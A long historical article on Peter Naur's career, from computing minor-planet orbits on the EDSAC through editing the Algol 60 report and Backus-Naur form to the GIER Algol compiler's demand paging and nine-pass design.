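# Peter Naur: his career from astronomy to Algol 60, datalogy and the Turing Award

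## From astronomy to programming: the EDSAC and the orbit of a minor planet

Peter Naur (1928–2016) was a Danish astronomer who became a programmer and later the University of Copenhagen's first professor of datalogy, his name for computer science. He edited the 1960 report that defined Algol 60, an international programming language. The notation for its grammar, Backus-Naur form, is named after him and the American John Backus. He also worked on compilers, the programs that make such languages usable, and wrote for decades about what programmers do. He received the 2005 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. In *Nomination of Dr. Peter Naur for the ACM Turing Award*, the computer scientist Brinch Hansen (2002) called him the "driving intellectual force" behind the definition of Algol 60, though a committee of thirteen, including Naur, produced the final design.

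### Comets by hand

As a teenager, Naur learned the constellations in Copenhagen during the wartime blackout, but he soon turned mainly to calculation. In *Beyond what we imagined*, he told Carmichael that the university observatory received telegrams about new comets from all over the world, and that he worked out their orbits. He began publishing results in 1943, the year he turned fifteen. In *Impressions of the Early Days of Programming*, Naur (1980) recalled that the observatory's staff taught him to find an orbit from observations, follow a body forward in time under Newton's laws, and correct an orbit by least squares. The work was long and tedious, and K. A. Thernøe, at the same observatory, was designing a purely mechanical machine to do it automatically. Thernøe never built the machine, but the idea stayed with Naur.

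According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Peter Naur*, he entered Copenhagen University in 1947 and received his degree in astronomy in 1949. He then planned a year at Cambridge with the help of his professor, Bengt Strömgren, who already knew about Cambridge's new electronic computer. Naur arrived on 4 October 1950 and meant to spend his first months observing, but the English weather had made him stop by January.

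Naur had meanwhile seen the EDSAC (Electronic Delay Storage Automatic Calculator). One day in November, after a lecture at the Mathematical Laboratory, he skipped the tea and walked through a door towards a tangle of wires and valves. The machine was working on an equation about the interior of stars while a teleprinter typed the answers in a neat table. In *Lidt om regnemaskinen EDSAC*, an article for Danish astronomy readers, Naur described the sight as almost too incredible to be true.

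### What the EDSAC did

Naur explained the machine to those readers by comparing it with a person who has a desk calculator, a pencil and some paper. Part of the paper holds the formulas, the rest holds the numbers worked out so far, and the person looks from one to the other. The EDSAC's store took the place of the paper. In 1951 it had 512 numbered locations, each of which could hold either a five-digit number or an order, one elementary step for the machine. Each order used one of eighteen letters to specify the operation. The order A 14 meant "add the number in location 14 to the running total", and E 50 meant "if the running total is zero or positive, jump to the order in location 50". The machine carried out about 650 orders a second on average, according to figures from the University of Cambridge.

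A program is a list of orders, and a stored-program computer keeps its program in the same store as its numbers. The EDSAC, in service from May 1949, was the first practical one. Orders go in on the same punched paper tape as the data, so a new problem needs only a new tape. A less obvious benefit is that a program can do arithmetic on its own orders, because they are stored as patterns of digits. For instance, it can add 1 to the address in an order so that the same order works on the next number.

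A subroutine is a piece of program that does one job, such as finding a sine or printing a number, and can be called from many places in a larger program. The main program jumps to the subroutine, which ends with a jump back to the order after the call. Cambridge had a metal cabinet full of subroutines on paper tape, and users copied the ones they needed onto their own tapes. It had no programming language in the later sense, a notation for writing formulas instead of machine orders, and no compiler, a program that translates such a language into machine orders. The nearest thing was a set of about forty "initial orders" by David Wheeler of the laboratory, which took a letter and a decimal address from the tape and put the binary equivalent in the store.

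### An inverse cube

Naur wanted an astrophysical problem for the machine but could not think of one. In February 1951 he settled for the motion of a minor planet, or asteroid, under the pull of the Sun and seven major planets, a problem he knew thoroughly from hand calculation. The motion has to be calculated in steps because no single formula gives it. Each step works out the asteroid's acceleration from the current positions of all the bodies, then uses it to find where the asteroid will be twenty days later.

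The formula for each pull contains an inverse cube. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance d, and the direction of the pull is the vector from the asteroid to the planet divided by its length, d. Multiplying 1/d² by this direction gives (P − p)/d³, where P and p stand for the three coordinates of the planet and of the asteroid. Pythagoras' theorem gives d² without a square root, so the central piece of the program had to take x = d² and compute 1/d³, which is x to the power −3/2.

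He started on this subroutine on 20 February. The EDSAC could add, subtract and multiply, but it had no order for division or for roots. The way round this is an iteration: guess an answer y, then improve it with

new y = y × (3/2 − ½ · x³ · y²)

and repeat. If y is already right, x³y² equals 1, so the bracket equals 1 and nothing changes. If y is a little too small, the bracket is larger than 1 and y grows. The formula is the one Naur printed in his Danish article; the following numbers are only an illustration. Take two bodies 2 units apart, so that x is 4, x³ is 64 and the right answer is 1/8, or 0.125. Guess 0.1. The formula gives 0.118, then 0.12442, then 0.124996, and the fourth round is correct to nine decimals.

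A number like 64 would not have fitted on the EDSAC, which worked in fractions between −1 and 1. A programmer had to shrink each quantity by a suitable factor, keep track of the factor and undo the scaling later, without losing too many digits. Naur recalled being "immediately thrown into problems of scale factors".

On 7 March Naur punched his first program and ran it before lunch. It produced a few meaningless characters, and he suggested that the machine might be at fault. Eric Mutch, his daily contact at the laboratory, ran the tape again with the same result, then glanced at the program and saw that Naur had misunderstood how the input and output orders worked. The test on 8 March failed because of something else Naur had missed, but the subroutine worked on 9 March.

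He went on tinkering with it for months. At one point he made the iteration stop when two successive values were exactly equal, and the values on the printout never settled. J. C. P. Miller, of the laboratory's senior staff, saw the trouble at once and said "It swings!" Presumably rounding was pushing the last digit back and forth. Naur ended up using a fixed number of rounds. (The version in the Danish article has a different cure. From a suitable first guess the values can only climb, so the program stops as soon as one fails to.)

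### Half the input

A first version of the whole program was running around 20 March, a month after Naur had started with no programming experience. He later attributed this quick progress to the laboratory's good tools and to his problem already being a fixed procedure, which he only had to transfer to the EDSAC.

He had transferred it too faithfully. Astronomers measure the asteroid's position from the Sun, but the planets pull on the Sun too, and one has to subtract that. For each planet the full expression is proportional to its mass times

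(P − p)/d³ − P/D³

where D is the planet's distance from the Sun. The second part, which astronomers call the indirect term, has nothing to do with the asteroid. The British tables of planetary coordinates therefore supplied it ready-made, to save labour for people calculating by hand. Naur took it from the tables as he always had, so his tapes needed six numbers per planet per date: three coordinates and three components of the indirect term. The printed terms also included a factor that depended on the length of the time step, and handling it was a major part of the difficulty of the first version. No sooner had he got all this to work than he realised that the machine could compute the indirect terms from the coordinates, mostly with program he already had. It is, after all, one more inverse cube. He called this the happiest of many joyful moments in the project.

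The revision was nearly ready when the EDSAC closed for Easter, from 23 to 26 March, so Naur could only check the program at his desk. It worked immediately when he got back to the machine, and he wrote in 1980 that the experience had influenced his attitude to avoiding program errors ever since.

Storage space was also a concern. One of the sixteen mercury tubes that made up the store was usually unreliable, so careful programmers used only 480 locations. Since much of the calculation was the same for each of the three coordinates, Naur wrote a subroutine that ran any piece of program three times and adjusted the addresses between runs. The subroutine saved space but slowed the program, and he dropped it in 1953, when the store was twice as large.

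### Nemausa and the star catalogues

The asteroid was 51 Nemausa, and the Copenhagen astronomers wanted its orbit to check the positions of stars. An observer photographs an asteroid and measures its place against the stars around it, using a catalogue for the stars' positions. If the catalogue puts those stars slightly too far north, the asteroid will seem too far north as well. Astronomers can follow the asteroid through several revolutions and fit the best possible orbit to the observations. Any systematic discrepancy that remains points to an error in the catalogue. Strömgren had started the project, and Ole Møller had done much of the early work. Gutierrez Alonso, an astronomer in Santiago, explained in *Observaciones del planetoide (51) Nemausa durante los años 1951-1954* that Nemausa suited the project because it always appears close to the celestial equator when it is best placed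 for observation, and because it is bright enough for telescopes of moderate size. Her observatory contributed 133 positions.

Naur planned to compute a hundred years of motion, but the laboratory's rebuilding of the EDSAC and a year in the United States delayed this until the summer of 1953. Even after the halving, the input came to 37,800 numbers, or more than 200,000 digits. It covered about 1,800 dates at 20-day steps, with 3 coordinates for each of 7 planets. He prepared it alone in June and July. He punched each tape twice, compared the two on a special machine and made a corrected third copy. Then he used the EDSAC to take differences between successive values, because a planet moves smoothly and a wrong digit shows up as a jump. The final tape also carried a check sum for every date. In the long night runs of late July, the sum failed only once. Naur pulled the tape back, tried again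 and got the same failure. He then examined the paper and found a small translucent spot where a hole might have been. He inked it over and the run continued.

With a desk calculator, one step had taken Naur about two hours at best. The EDSAC needed 45 seconds in 1951 and 22 seconds in 1953. At the 1953 speed, 1,800 steps come to eleven hours by machine, not counting the two months of tape preparation, compared with 3,600 hours by hand.

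The work became his doctoral thesis of 1957, *Minor planet 51 Nemausa and the fundamental system of declinations*. According to Gutierrez Alonso, Naur used 750 photographic positions from 1943 to 1954, in 27 series from observatories as far apart as Tashkent and Santiago, and combined them into 28 averaged positions. He derived a correction of +0.10 arcseconds (one 36,000th of a degree), with a mean error of 0.04 arcseconds, to the declinations (the celestial equivalent of latitude) near the equator in FK3, a fundamental star catalogue. The correction is two and a half times its mean error, so it is probably real but not very secure, even after a century of computed motion.

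### sin(x), sixteen machines and DASK

In the summer of 1951 Naur met Wheeler in the hall of the Mathematical Laboratory and asked about letting users write mathematical expressions such as sin(x) or cos(x). Wheeler answered, "That is unnecessary since we have the library of subroutines." Naur told the story in his memoir to argue that the library was so effective that it made the Cambridge staff less open to algebraic notation.

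Using the library's cosine subroutine, T3, was much easier than writing one, but much harder than writing cos(x). The programmer copied T3 onto their own tape, preceded by symbols that fixed its place in the store and by a parameter in location 45. The program then put x in location 4 and called the subroutine, which delivered half the cosine of a multiple of x.

Naur spent April 1952 to May 1953 in the United States, dividing his time between observatories and computers. He took a course on the commercial Univac in New York, saw the machines at Princeton, Washington, Harvard, Los Angeles and Berkeley, and used IBM punched-card equipment to solve equations for the interiors of stars. In November 1953 he went to Stockholm to see the Swedish machine Besk. He wrote up his conclusions in a Danish report dated May 1954, which he later published in English in *A View of Computers of 1952* (Naur,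 1997). The report compares sixteen laboratory and commercial machines. Naur warned readers that he had worked with only one of them, the EDSAC, and that Cambridge had strongly influenced his views.

Naur's report centres on the distinction between the internal code, the pattern of digits in the store, and the external code, which people write on paper and punch in tape. Besk's programmers kept the two as close as possible. To fetch the number in location 28 and subtract the one in location 228, they wrote 01C70:0E42B. The EDSAC's first code had A 28 L and S 228 L for the same job. Naur argued that the external code is pure convention and should therefore be chosen to make the coder's work easiest. In his experience, the hard part of using a computer was getting rid of elementary mistakes. For example, a coder who left out an order had to move all the later ones along by one location, and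 might then forget to correct an address that referred to them. In the EDSAC's second code, a letter at the end of an order could stand for a starting address, which the machine added as it read the tape, so a user could shift a whole subroutine by changing one number.

Naur also answered objections. Some people thought that translating orders as they were read in would waste the computer's time. Naur replied that a tape reader could manage hardly more than 200 symbols a second, and that Besk could carry out many orders between two symbols. Others disliked that two different written orders could produce the same stored one, which made it impossible to check the store directly against the page. Naur thought this an advantage, since people get used to their own mistakes and notice them again when the program looks unfamiliar. He supported this only with his own experience, and it is the weaker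 of the two replies. The sin(x) of 1951 did not reappear in the report, in which Naur recommended Cambridge's code as it stood.

The report ends with a list of Danish computing terms, because Naur disliked borrowing foreign words untranslated. For the computer's store, he preferred *lager* to *hukommelse* (memory). He had used *hukommelse* throughout his EDSAC article, but now he found it long and objected that it "suggests irrelevant associations".

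Denmark was by then preparing to build a computer. Hansen's *DASK* traces the plan to a committee that the Academy of Technical Sciences set up in 1947, whose chairman, Richard Petersen, later secured a grant of 900,000 kroner. Kluver's *From Research Institute to Computer Company* stresses the personal contacts between Danish and Swedish scientists. The plan led to DASK, a modified version of Besk, and an institute called Regnecentralen to build and run it. Naur, who was still employed at the observatory, advised Regnecentralen on assembly language (the code in which programmers wrote their orders) and on aids for finding errors. By his own account in 1997, DASK combined Besk's hardware with a program organisation along the lines of his report, which fits his advisory role.

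Sources disagree about when Regnecentralen was founded and when DASK was completed. The IEEE Computer Society's *Niels Ivar Bech*, a profile of the institute's director, gives 1953 for the founding and 1957 for DASK becoming operational. Kluver and the University of Copenhagen's *Before the department* both date the institute to 1955, and Hansen dates DASK's official inauguration to 13 February 1958. In *Young astronomer in Denmark 1946 to 1958*, Høg (2015) recalls that he and Naur, his mentor at the observatory, took two sets of equations with eleven unknowns each to the DASK centre. A week later, on 13 February 1958, they received the solutions and a bill for 45 kroner. DASK was therefore doing paid work by the day of its inauguration and may well have run trial jobs in 1957, but February 1958 is the better date for the finished machine.

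Naur spent those years at the observatory's new site at Brorfelde, 50 kilometres from Copenhagen, working on the clocks and electronics of a telescope for measuring star positions. Strömgren had moved to the United States, and Naur sometimes told Høg that the observatory's leadership was unsatisfactory, even incompetent. In January 1959, to Høg's great surprise, Naur left astronomy and joined Regnecentralen to work on programming languages.

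## The Algol 60 report and Backus-Naur form

Naur joined Regnecentralen to work on a language that was about seven months old. Four Americans and four Europeans had designed it in Zürich at the end of May 1958. They called it the International Algebraic Language, but the name Algol, for "algorithmic language", soon replaced this, and their version became known as Algol 58.

### Why a common language

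By 1957 American programmers had several programming languages, most of them specific to one kind of computer. IBM had designed Fortran, for instance, for its 704. On 10 May 1957, twelve representatives of computer users' groups signed a resolution in Los Angeles asking the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American professional society, to work towards a universal language. Bemer's *A Politico-Social History of Algol* prints the resolution.

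Europe had far fewer computers and little to standardise. After a conference at Darmstadt in 1955, GAMM, a German-based society for applied mathematics, set up a committee to design a language. The committee had nearly finished by 1957, but it decided that another competing language was unnecessary and proposed a joint design to the ACM. According to de Beer (2007), in *ALGOL, more than just ALGOL*, the Americans hoped to capture their existing languages in one standard, while the Europeans were creating their first from scratch.

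They also disagreed about the decimal point, which Europeans write as a comma. Joseph Wegstein, one of the Americans, avoided the dispute by separating three levels: a reference language for the definition, a publication language for print, and a hardware representation for each computer's character set.

Naur (1983) wrote in *This Week's Citation Classic* that he and his colleagues at Regnecentralen also saw the international project as a help to their own programming work and as "a counteragent to the dominance of IBM and Fortran". A language that belonged to no manufacturer could run on Regnecentralen's DASK as well as on an IBM 704.

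### What Algol 58 left open

The Zürich committee described its language in a mix of English and patterns. A number or a variable was an expression, and if E1 and E2 were expressions, so were E1 + E2 and E1 × E2. The expression a + b × c fits both patterns. It is a sum if E1 is a and E2 is b × c, and a product if E1 is a + b and E2 is c. People learn in school to multiply first, but a compiler needs an explicit rule. The patterns worked even less well for procedures, Algol's version of subroutines, and Europeans spent much of 1959 arguing about procedures and about where in a program a variable's name should be valid.

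The European discussions of Algol took place largely in the *Algol Bulletin*. About forty people met in Copenhagen in February 1959 to discuss implementing the language on their machines, and Regnecentralen began publishing the bulletin in March. Naur edited the first fifteen issues, until June 1962. By de Beer's count, the discussions eventually involved almost 50 centres and 74 people.

Backus, who had led the Fortran project at IBM, presented a paper at a UNESCO conference in Paris in June 1959. It described the syntax of Algol 58, meaning which strings of symbols are legal programs, in a formal notation. Naur recalled, in a passage quoted in the Computer History Museum's collection of Algol documents, that he got through the formalism and saw its value only in October, "during a second phase of studying". In November about fifty people met in Paris and chose seven European delegates,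 including Naur, for a final conference. The seven met at Mainz from 14 to 16 December, mostly to discuss blocks and procedures. Naur then drafted the whole report in a modified form of Backus's notation.

### How the notation works

A Backus-Naur description is a list of replacement rules. This one defines an unsigned integer:

```
<unsigned integer> ::= <digit> | <unsigned integer> <digit>
```

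The angle brackets mark the name of a class of strings, `::=` means "may be", and the upright bar means "or". So an unsigned integer is either a digit, or an unsigned integer followed by a digit. Another rule lists the ten digits. To show that 407 is legal, start with the name and keep replacing:

```
<unsigned integer>
<unsigned integer> <digit>
<unsigned integer> <digit> <digit>
<digit> <digit> <digit>
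407
```

The second and third lines use the second alternative, the fourth uses the first, and the last picks a digit for each place. The definition is recursive, meaning that the thing defined appears in its own definition, so one short line can cover integers of any length, including some too long for any computer's store. Daylight (2011) regards this as Backus's great leap, because Fortran's definition had included the machine's limits by requiring numbers to be smaller than 10 to the power 38.

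The notation also settles a + b × c. Cut down to two operators, the rules for expressions are:

```
<term> ::= <factor> | <term> × <factor>
<expression> ::= <term> | <expression> + <term>
```

In a + b × c, the letters a, b and c are factors. What follows a plus sign must be a term, and b × c is one. Adding first would require a + b to be a term, which no rule allows, so the multiplication is done first.

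Backus had already split expressions up in this way. Without the alternatives that allow a sign in front, his rule and the one in the 1960 report look like this side by side:

```
Backus:  <ar exp> :≡ <term> or
                     <ar exp> + <term> or <ar exp> - <term>

Naur:    <simple arithmetic expression> ::= <term> |
                     <simple arithmetic expression> <adding operator> <term>
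```

Naur replaced `:≡` with `::=` and `or` with `|`. He also gave plus and minus their own class here, which reduced three alternatives to two. He wrote the class names out in full, which made the rules easier to read and let the English paragraphs use the same terms, so "unsigned integer" in a sentence meant exactly what the formula defined.

### Six days in Paris

Thirteen people met in Paris from 11 to 16 January 1960. A fourteenth, the American delegate William Turanski, had died shortly before when a car hit him. Their working papers are now public. In November 2025, McJones announced in *Peter Naur ALGOL 60 papers* that Naur's son Thorkil had scanned his father's collection and put it online, along with a recording of Naur's 1972 talk on how Algol 60 came about.

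Naur's draft, the conference's Document 5, is dated 9 January, two days before the opening, and runs to eighteen pages. For most elements of the language, he gave the syntax in formulas, then some examples, then the meaning in English, and the final report follows the same plan. But he left out much that was controversial. He did not define the if-statement or the for-statement, and his account of procedures was incomplete.

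The committee took the draft as its basis on the fourth day. From then on, members wrote their proposed changes in the draft's form and voted on them one by one. Friedrich Bauer, one of the German delegates, objected in 1978 to the idea that anyone had "chosen" the draft. He complained that nobody had asked Naur to write it, so it was a *fait accompli* and the committee "was simply forced" to use it. The dates partly support his account. Dansk Datahistorisk Forening's catalogue of the scanned papers, *Bits:Keyword/PERSONS/PETER NAUR*, lists a summary of the "Parameter Replacement Rules Of Document 5" from 13 January, the day before the formal choice. Bauer conceded that the draft had helped the committee to finish in six days.

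Backus was much warmer, saying at a 1978 conference on the history of programming languages that when Naur came to Paris, Algol was "all written down already in his notebook", and that the language would not have come about without this preparation. That is generous, considering what the draft lacked. Six of the thirty numbered papers from the Paris conference have "procedure" in their titles, and the final rules for calling a procedure differ greatly from Naur's.

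They were not final on 16 January either. Within twelve hours of the meeting's close, Naur thought he had found inconsistencies in the procedure rules, and on 17 January he wrote to all the members. By 26 January eleven of the other twelve had sent letters or telegrams; the catalogue lists nothing from Bernard Vauquois. Naur sent a second circular on 4 February, and more letters followed until 26 February. Members found that they had voted for proposals that only the proposer understood. One of the suggestions sent by post eventually solved the problem. Regnecentralen's edition of the report is dated 1 March 1960 (de Beer gives 2 March), and a sheet of corrections followed on 10 March. The *Communications of the ACM* published the report in May as *Report on the Algorithmic Language ALGOL 60* (Backus, Bauer and colleagues, 1960).

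### Whose notation?

In a 1980 account quoted by Brinch Hansen, Backus said that he had "hastily adapted" the productions of the logician Emil Post, which are also replacement rules. Backus's 1959 paper drew no response, and as far as he knew its only reader was Peter Naur, who improved the notation and then used it in the definitive paper on Algol 60.

People at first called the notation Backus normal form. Donald Knuth, an American computer scientist, proposed in 1964 that the N in BNF should stand for Naur. He thought Naur's additions "quite important", but he mainly argued that Backus's work "would have become virtually lost" if Naur had not seen its potential.

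Bauer's recollections count against this. He wrote that he and the other German-speaking delegates had wanted a form like Backus's for the Paris report all along, and some of them already knew equivalent methods from mathematical logic. De Beer found no trace of any debate about the notation before or during the conference, although Naur had expected to have to persuade people. So the paper had more than one sympathetic reader. But none of the others had written out a language in the notation, and de Beer doubts that the committee would have used anything so formal without Naur's draft. He calls Naur's changes to the symbols "not fundamental", and the comparison above supports him. Naur's claim to the N rests on his having used the notation for a whole language in a report that was widely read in the field.

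Naur reportedly preferred "Backus normal form" but did not insist on it. In 1983 he wrote that the notation was generally known as "BNF or Backus-Naur-form".

### What the formulas cannot do

Consider this small program:

```
begin integer i; j := 1 end
```

A program that uses a variable j without declaring it can obey every syntax rule and still not be legal Algol 60. The formulas require declarations to come before statements, but they cannot require a name in a statement to match one in a declaration, because each rule replaces its symbol without regard to the rest of the program. The committee wrote that requirement in English instead. The *Revised Report on the Algorithmic Language Algol 60*, the corrected 1963 version by Backus, Bauer and colleagues, states that "all identifiers of a program must be declared", apart from labels, the parameters of procedures and possibly standard functions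 such as sin. (This gave a different answer to the question Naur had asked Wheeler in 1951.) The report also uses English to require that a call supply as many parameters as the procedure has, and to explain what every construction does when it runs.

Much of this English concerns blocks. A block is a group of declarations and statements between `begin` and `end`, and the names it declares exist only inside it. The part of the program where a name is valid is its scope. The following program, which is only an illustration, has one block inside another:

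```
begin integer n, r;
   integer procedure fact(k); value k; integer k;
      fact := if k = 0 then 1 else k × fact(k - 1);
   n := 10;
   begin integer n;
      n := 3;
      r := fact(n)
   end;
   r := r + n
end
```

The inner block declares its own n and sets it to 3. While that block runs, the outer n is inaccessible but keeps its value of 10. The inner block does not declare r, so r refers to the same variable in both blocks. A programmer can therefore write a block without checking whether the rest of the program uses the same names for other things.

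The recursive procedure `fact` computes a factorial by calling itself. `fact(3)` is 3 × `fact(2)`, `fact(2)` is 2 × `fact(1)`, `fact(1)` is 1 × `fact(0)`, and `fact(0)` is 1. The answer is 6, and r ends up as 16. At the deepest point four calls are unfinished, each with its own k (3, 2, 1 and 0). Dijkstra, who worked in Amsterdam and later became one of the best-known theorists of programming, recalled his awe at how the report tied the scope of a name in the text to the lifetime of the variable in the computation.

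The word `value` tells the computer to work out the parameter once and hand over the result. Without it, Algol 60 uses call by name: the expression in the call replaces the parameter throughout the procedure. One of the report's examples is a procedure that adds up a × b while a counter p runs from 1 to k. The sample call is

```
Innerproduct(A[t,P,u], B[P], 10, P, Y)
```

Since P replaces p, and `A[t,P,u]` and `B[P]` replace a and b, each pass through the loop uses the next pair of elements, and Y receives the sum of ten different products. If a and b were called by value, the procedure would multiply the same two numbers ten times. Programmers call this technique Jensen's device, after Naur's colleague Jørn Jensen. It is powerful and hard to follow, because a procedure can change variables that its own text never mentions. The committee settled on the two kinds of parameter under great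 time pressure, and call by name became one of the most controversial features of the language.

### How recursion got in

Recursive procedures were new in 1960, and few people who did numerical work saw a use for them. John McCarthy, who had just built recursion into Lisp, his language for handling lists, argued for it on the Algol committee. In Paris the members rejected a proposal to add a keyword, `recursive`, to mark such procedures. De Beer finds it unclear whether they meant to reject recursion or only the keyword. McCarthy later remembered a vote against recursive procedures themselves.

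The final text allows them all the same. *How recursion got into programming* (van Emden, 2014) quotes Naur's account. On about 10 February 1960, Adriaan van Wijngaarden, the Dutch delegate, telephoned Naur on behalf of himself and Dijkstra. They had noticed that the draft did not cover every use of a procedure's name inside its own body. In the program above, the draft covered `fact` on the left of `:=`, where it receives the result, but gave no meaning to `fact` in `fact(k - 1)`. They said that forbidding the ​second use would be complicated because a procedure can also reach itself indirectly. They proposed adding one sentence, to the effect that any other occurrence of the name inside the body "denotes activation of the procedure". Naur was "charmed with the boldness and simplicity of this suggestion" and added the sentence, knowing that there might be trouble.

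Bauer called this the "Amsterdam plot". Dijkstra cheerfully agreed in 2001 that the sentence had gone in "sneakily" and that nobody who had to approve the report noticed it. He dated the call to December 1959, which cannot be right, since the draft did not exist until January. Naur's date fits the correspondence. Van Wijngaarden had written to him on 4 February, and Bauer and his colleague Klaus Samelson wrote on the 12th, so Naur was in touch with the likely objectors when he added the sentence. Bauer's complaint about the procedure was fair.

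The opponents also argued, with good reason, that recursion made programs slower. If a program has no recursion, a compiler can give every variable a fixed place in the store. With `fact` there would be a single place for k, and the second call would overwrite the 3 that belongs to the first. The computer therefore has to allocate space while the program runs, which takes time. At a conference in Rome in March 1962, Samelson said that "the final judge in matters of efficiency is money". Another German speaker, Gerhard Seegmüller, won loud applause for hoping that they would not become "Algol play-boys". But by then Dijkstra and Jaap Zonneveld's compiler had handled recursion since August 1960, and the British programmer Tony Hoare had used recursion to express his sorting method, Quicksort.

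The added sentence probably did not change the language. If procedure f calls g and g calls f, then f starts again before it has finished, even though neither procedure's name occurs in its own body. Three later groups that tried to define a smaller Algol without recursion deleted the sentence, found that this was not enough, and had to add further prohibitions. *On the Origin of Recursive Procedures* (van den Hove d'Ertsenryck, 2015) argues that a procedure whose text mentions itself is logically distinct from one that is active more than once at a time, and that not everyone involved understood what their proposals implied. Naur decided to print the sentence, but he took the idea and the wording from Amsterdam, and the committee's rules for procedures already allowed recursion.

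### Faults and influence

Algol 60 had no standard way to read data or print results. Naur's draft had included input and output statements, but the final report did not, so each compiler writer invented their own. The equipment of the time could not handle the full set of 116 symbols. The report also contained ambiguities. According to Bemer, some of the Americans had only just returned from Paris when a breakaway group showed them ambiguities they had approved without noticing.

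Nine of the authors or their representatives met in Rome on 2 and 3 April 1962 to repair the text, and the revised report came out in January 1963. They made only the corrections they all agreed on and left five questions open, including call by name and side effects. If calling f(1) also changes x, for example, the value of x + f(1) may depend on which part the computer works out first. The authors passed these questions and the language to a working group of the International Federation for Information Processing, which, as de Beer notes, had no budget of its own.

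Many people admired the report anyway. Hoare judged in 1974 that the language improved on nearly all its successors as well as its predecessors, and he praised the "simplicity and clarity" of the description. Dijkstra called Algol 60 "an absolute miracle". Knuth wrote in "The remaining trouble spots in Algol 60" that the systematic syntax rules let people know exactly what the language was, to a degree nobody had achieved before. These remarks are not a balanced sample, because Brinch Hansen collected them to win Naur a prize.

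As less partisan evidence, Bemer cites a description of Fortran II in Backus-Naur form, which the *Communications of the ACM* printed in June 1962 under a title copied from the Algol report. It looked far more forbidding than that report because the notation exposed all of Fortran's exceptions. Programmers could now compare language designs on paper. They also adopted much of the Algol report's vocabulary, including "statement", "declaration" and "block", and Algol became the usual language for publishing algorithms.

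Algol did much less well as a counterweight to IBM. SHARE, an American users' group, had planned to drop Fortran for Algol but changed its mind, mainly because its members already had too many Fortran programs. In the late 1960s, Bemer estimated that the United States had about ten times as many programs in Fortran as in Algol. Europeans were more loyal to Algol, and the German Research Council, which paid for most university computers in the country, wanted each one to come with an Algol compiler.

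## The Gier Algol compiler and the study of how people program

Regnecentralen had its own Algol compiler by August 1961. Jørn Jensen, Per Mondrup and Naur wrote it for DASK and left out recursive procedures. DASK had a small, fast core store and a larger, slower magnetic drum. Programmers had to add notes to their Algol text to direct the use of the drum, as Jensen, Mondrup and Naur (1961) explained in *A storage allocation scheme for ALGOL 60*. Users liked the compiler, but its designers thought it was poor work and wanted another try, which they got with GIER in January 1962.

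### A thousand words of fast store

GIER, the transistor-based successor to DASK, began as a tool for geodesy, the measurement of the Earth's shape. According to *GIER* (Gram, Hestvik and colleagues, 1963), the machine's core store held 1,024 words of 42 bits each, and its drum held 12,800 words in 320 tracks of 40. Reading one track took 20 milliseconds, long enough for 400 additions. The finished translator filled 111 tracks, more than four times what the core store could hold, and it also needed room for its tables and the program it was translating.

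In his Turing Award lecture, *Computing Versus Human Thinking*, Naur (2007) said that the compiler he designed with Jensen succeeded because they treated storage allocation, rather than syntax analysis, as the main problem. Algol's blocks and procedures need a lot of bookkeeping while a program runs, and GIER had no instructions for it. Naur and Jensen therefore began with the "running system", the routines that do this bookkeeping, before turning to the translator.

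They kept variables on a stack, a method that Dijkstra had described in 1960. Naur's example has three nested blocks. The outer one declares n, the middle one declares k and an array A of 2n + 1 elements, and the inner one declares an array B of (n + 1) × k elements. The stack starts at location 825 and grows downwards:

| Values | n | A | k | B | Words in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 5, k = 6 | 825 | 814–824 | 813 | 777–812 | 49 |
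| n = 5, k = 8 | 825 | 814–824 | 813 | 765–812 | 61 |
| n = 20, k = 6 | 825 | 784–824 | 783 | 657–782 | 169 |
| n = 20, k = 8 | 825 | 784–824 | 783 | 615–782 | 211 |

When a block ends, its variables drop off the low end of the stack and the next block reuses the space. Recursion needs nothing extra, since each call of a procedure puts another set of variables on the stack.

The whole translated program stayed on the drum, divided into segments of one track each. The running system copied segments into the space below the stack in the core store as the program needed them. Each segment took up 41 words there, including one for administration. There was room for about fifteen segments when the variables took up 211 words, and for eighteen when they took up 49.

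A segment had to work wherever it was loaded in the core store, so jumps within it used a distance instead of an address. A jump to another segment went through the running system, which looked up the segment's track number in a table. If the segment was already in the core store, the program continued there. Otherwise, the running system fetched it from the drum and overwrote the segment that had gone unused the longest.

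This technique is now called demand paging. Brinch Hansen traces the idea to the British Atlas computer and stresses that GIER did it without any special hardware. Sestoft (2014), in *Early Nordic Compilers and Autocodes*, writes that the scheme "seems original and very effective". Both can be right if the originality lies in doing the whole job in software. Even a jump between two segments already in the core store went through the running system, and such jumps were one of the two main things that slowed programs down, along with finding array elements. The scheme handled only the program, so programmers who wanted arrays on the drum had to move them there themselves with built-in procedures.

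### Nine passes

The translator had the same shortage of space. Naur and Jensen divided it into nine passes, each small enough to fit in the core store with its tables. A pass read the whole text from the drum, in order, and wrote a changed version back. The following list combines the account in *GIER* with a table that Naur (2014) drew up in a letter to a computer archive:

| Pass | Direction | Job |
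|---|---|---|
| 1 | forward | Turn the characters on the tape into Algol symbols |
| 2 | forward | Assemble and match names |
| 3 | forward | Analyse and check the syntax |
| 4 | backward | Collect the declarations of each block |
| 5 | forward | Attach each description to every use of the name |
| 6 | forward | Check that uses match declarations |
| 7 | forward | Turn expressions into machine operations |
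| 8 | backward | Cut the program into segments and fill in jumps |
| 9 | – | Sort the segments on the drum |

The backward passes handle names that are used before they are defined. An Algol statement can jump to a label later in the same block, so a translator reading forwards reaches the jump before the label's definition. Pass 4 reads backwards from the end, so by the time it reaches the `begin` of a block, it has processed everything the block declares and can put the full list there. Pass 5 then reads forwards and reaches the list before any of the names are used.

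Passes 4 to 6 enforce the rules that the Algol report could state only in English, such as the rule that a program must declare its names. Pass 6 checks types by working through each expression much as the computer will later, but with types in place of values. Suppose i is an integer, x a real number and b a Boolean (true or false). The expression i + x > 2 is legal because integer plus real gives real, and comparing a real with an integer gives a Boolean. The compiler reports an error for b + 2 because no rule allows adding a Boolean to an integer. Naur called this method "pseudoevaluation" in a 1965 paper, which Sestoft quotes in *A history of compilers* (2014). One check covers every run because the types stay the same whatever numbers the program receives.

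Between passes, the program text was a string of numbers from 0 to 1023, which one shared routine could print. Naur's group tested the passes in order, starting with pass 1, so each pass received its input from passes that already worked, and the group could write all its test data as ordinary Algol programs. According to Brinch Hansen, they chose programs that would make every instruction in the compiler run at least once. This method can miss errors, since an instruction may work for some values but not others. The group first loaded more than half of the system into the machine, and completed its tests, between 2 and 24 August 1962.

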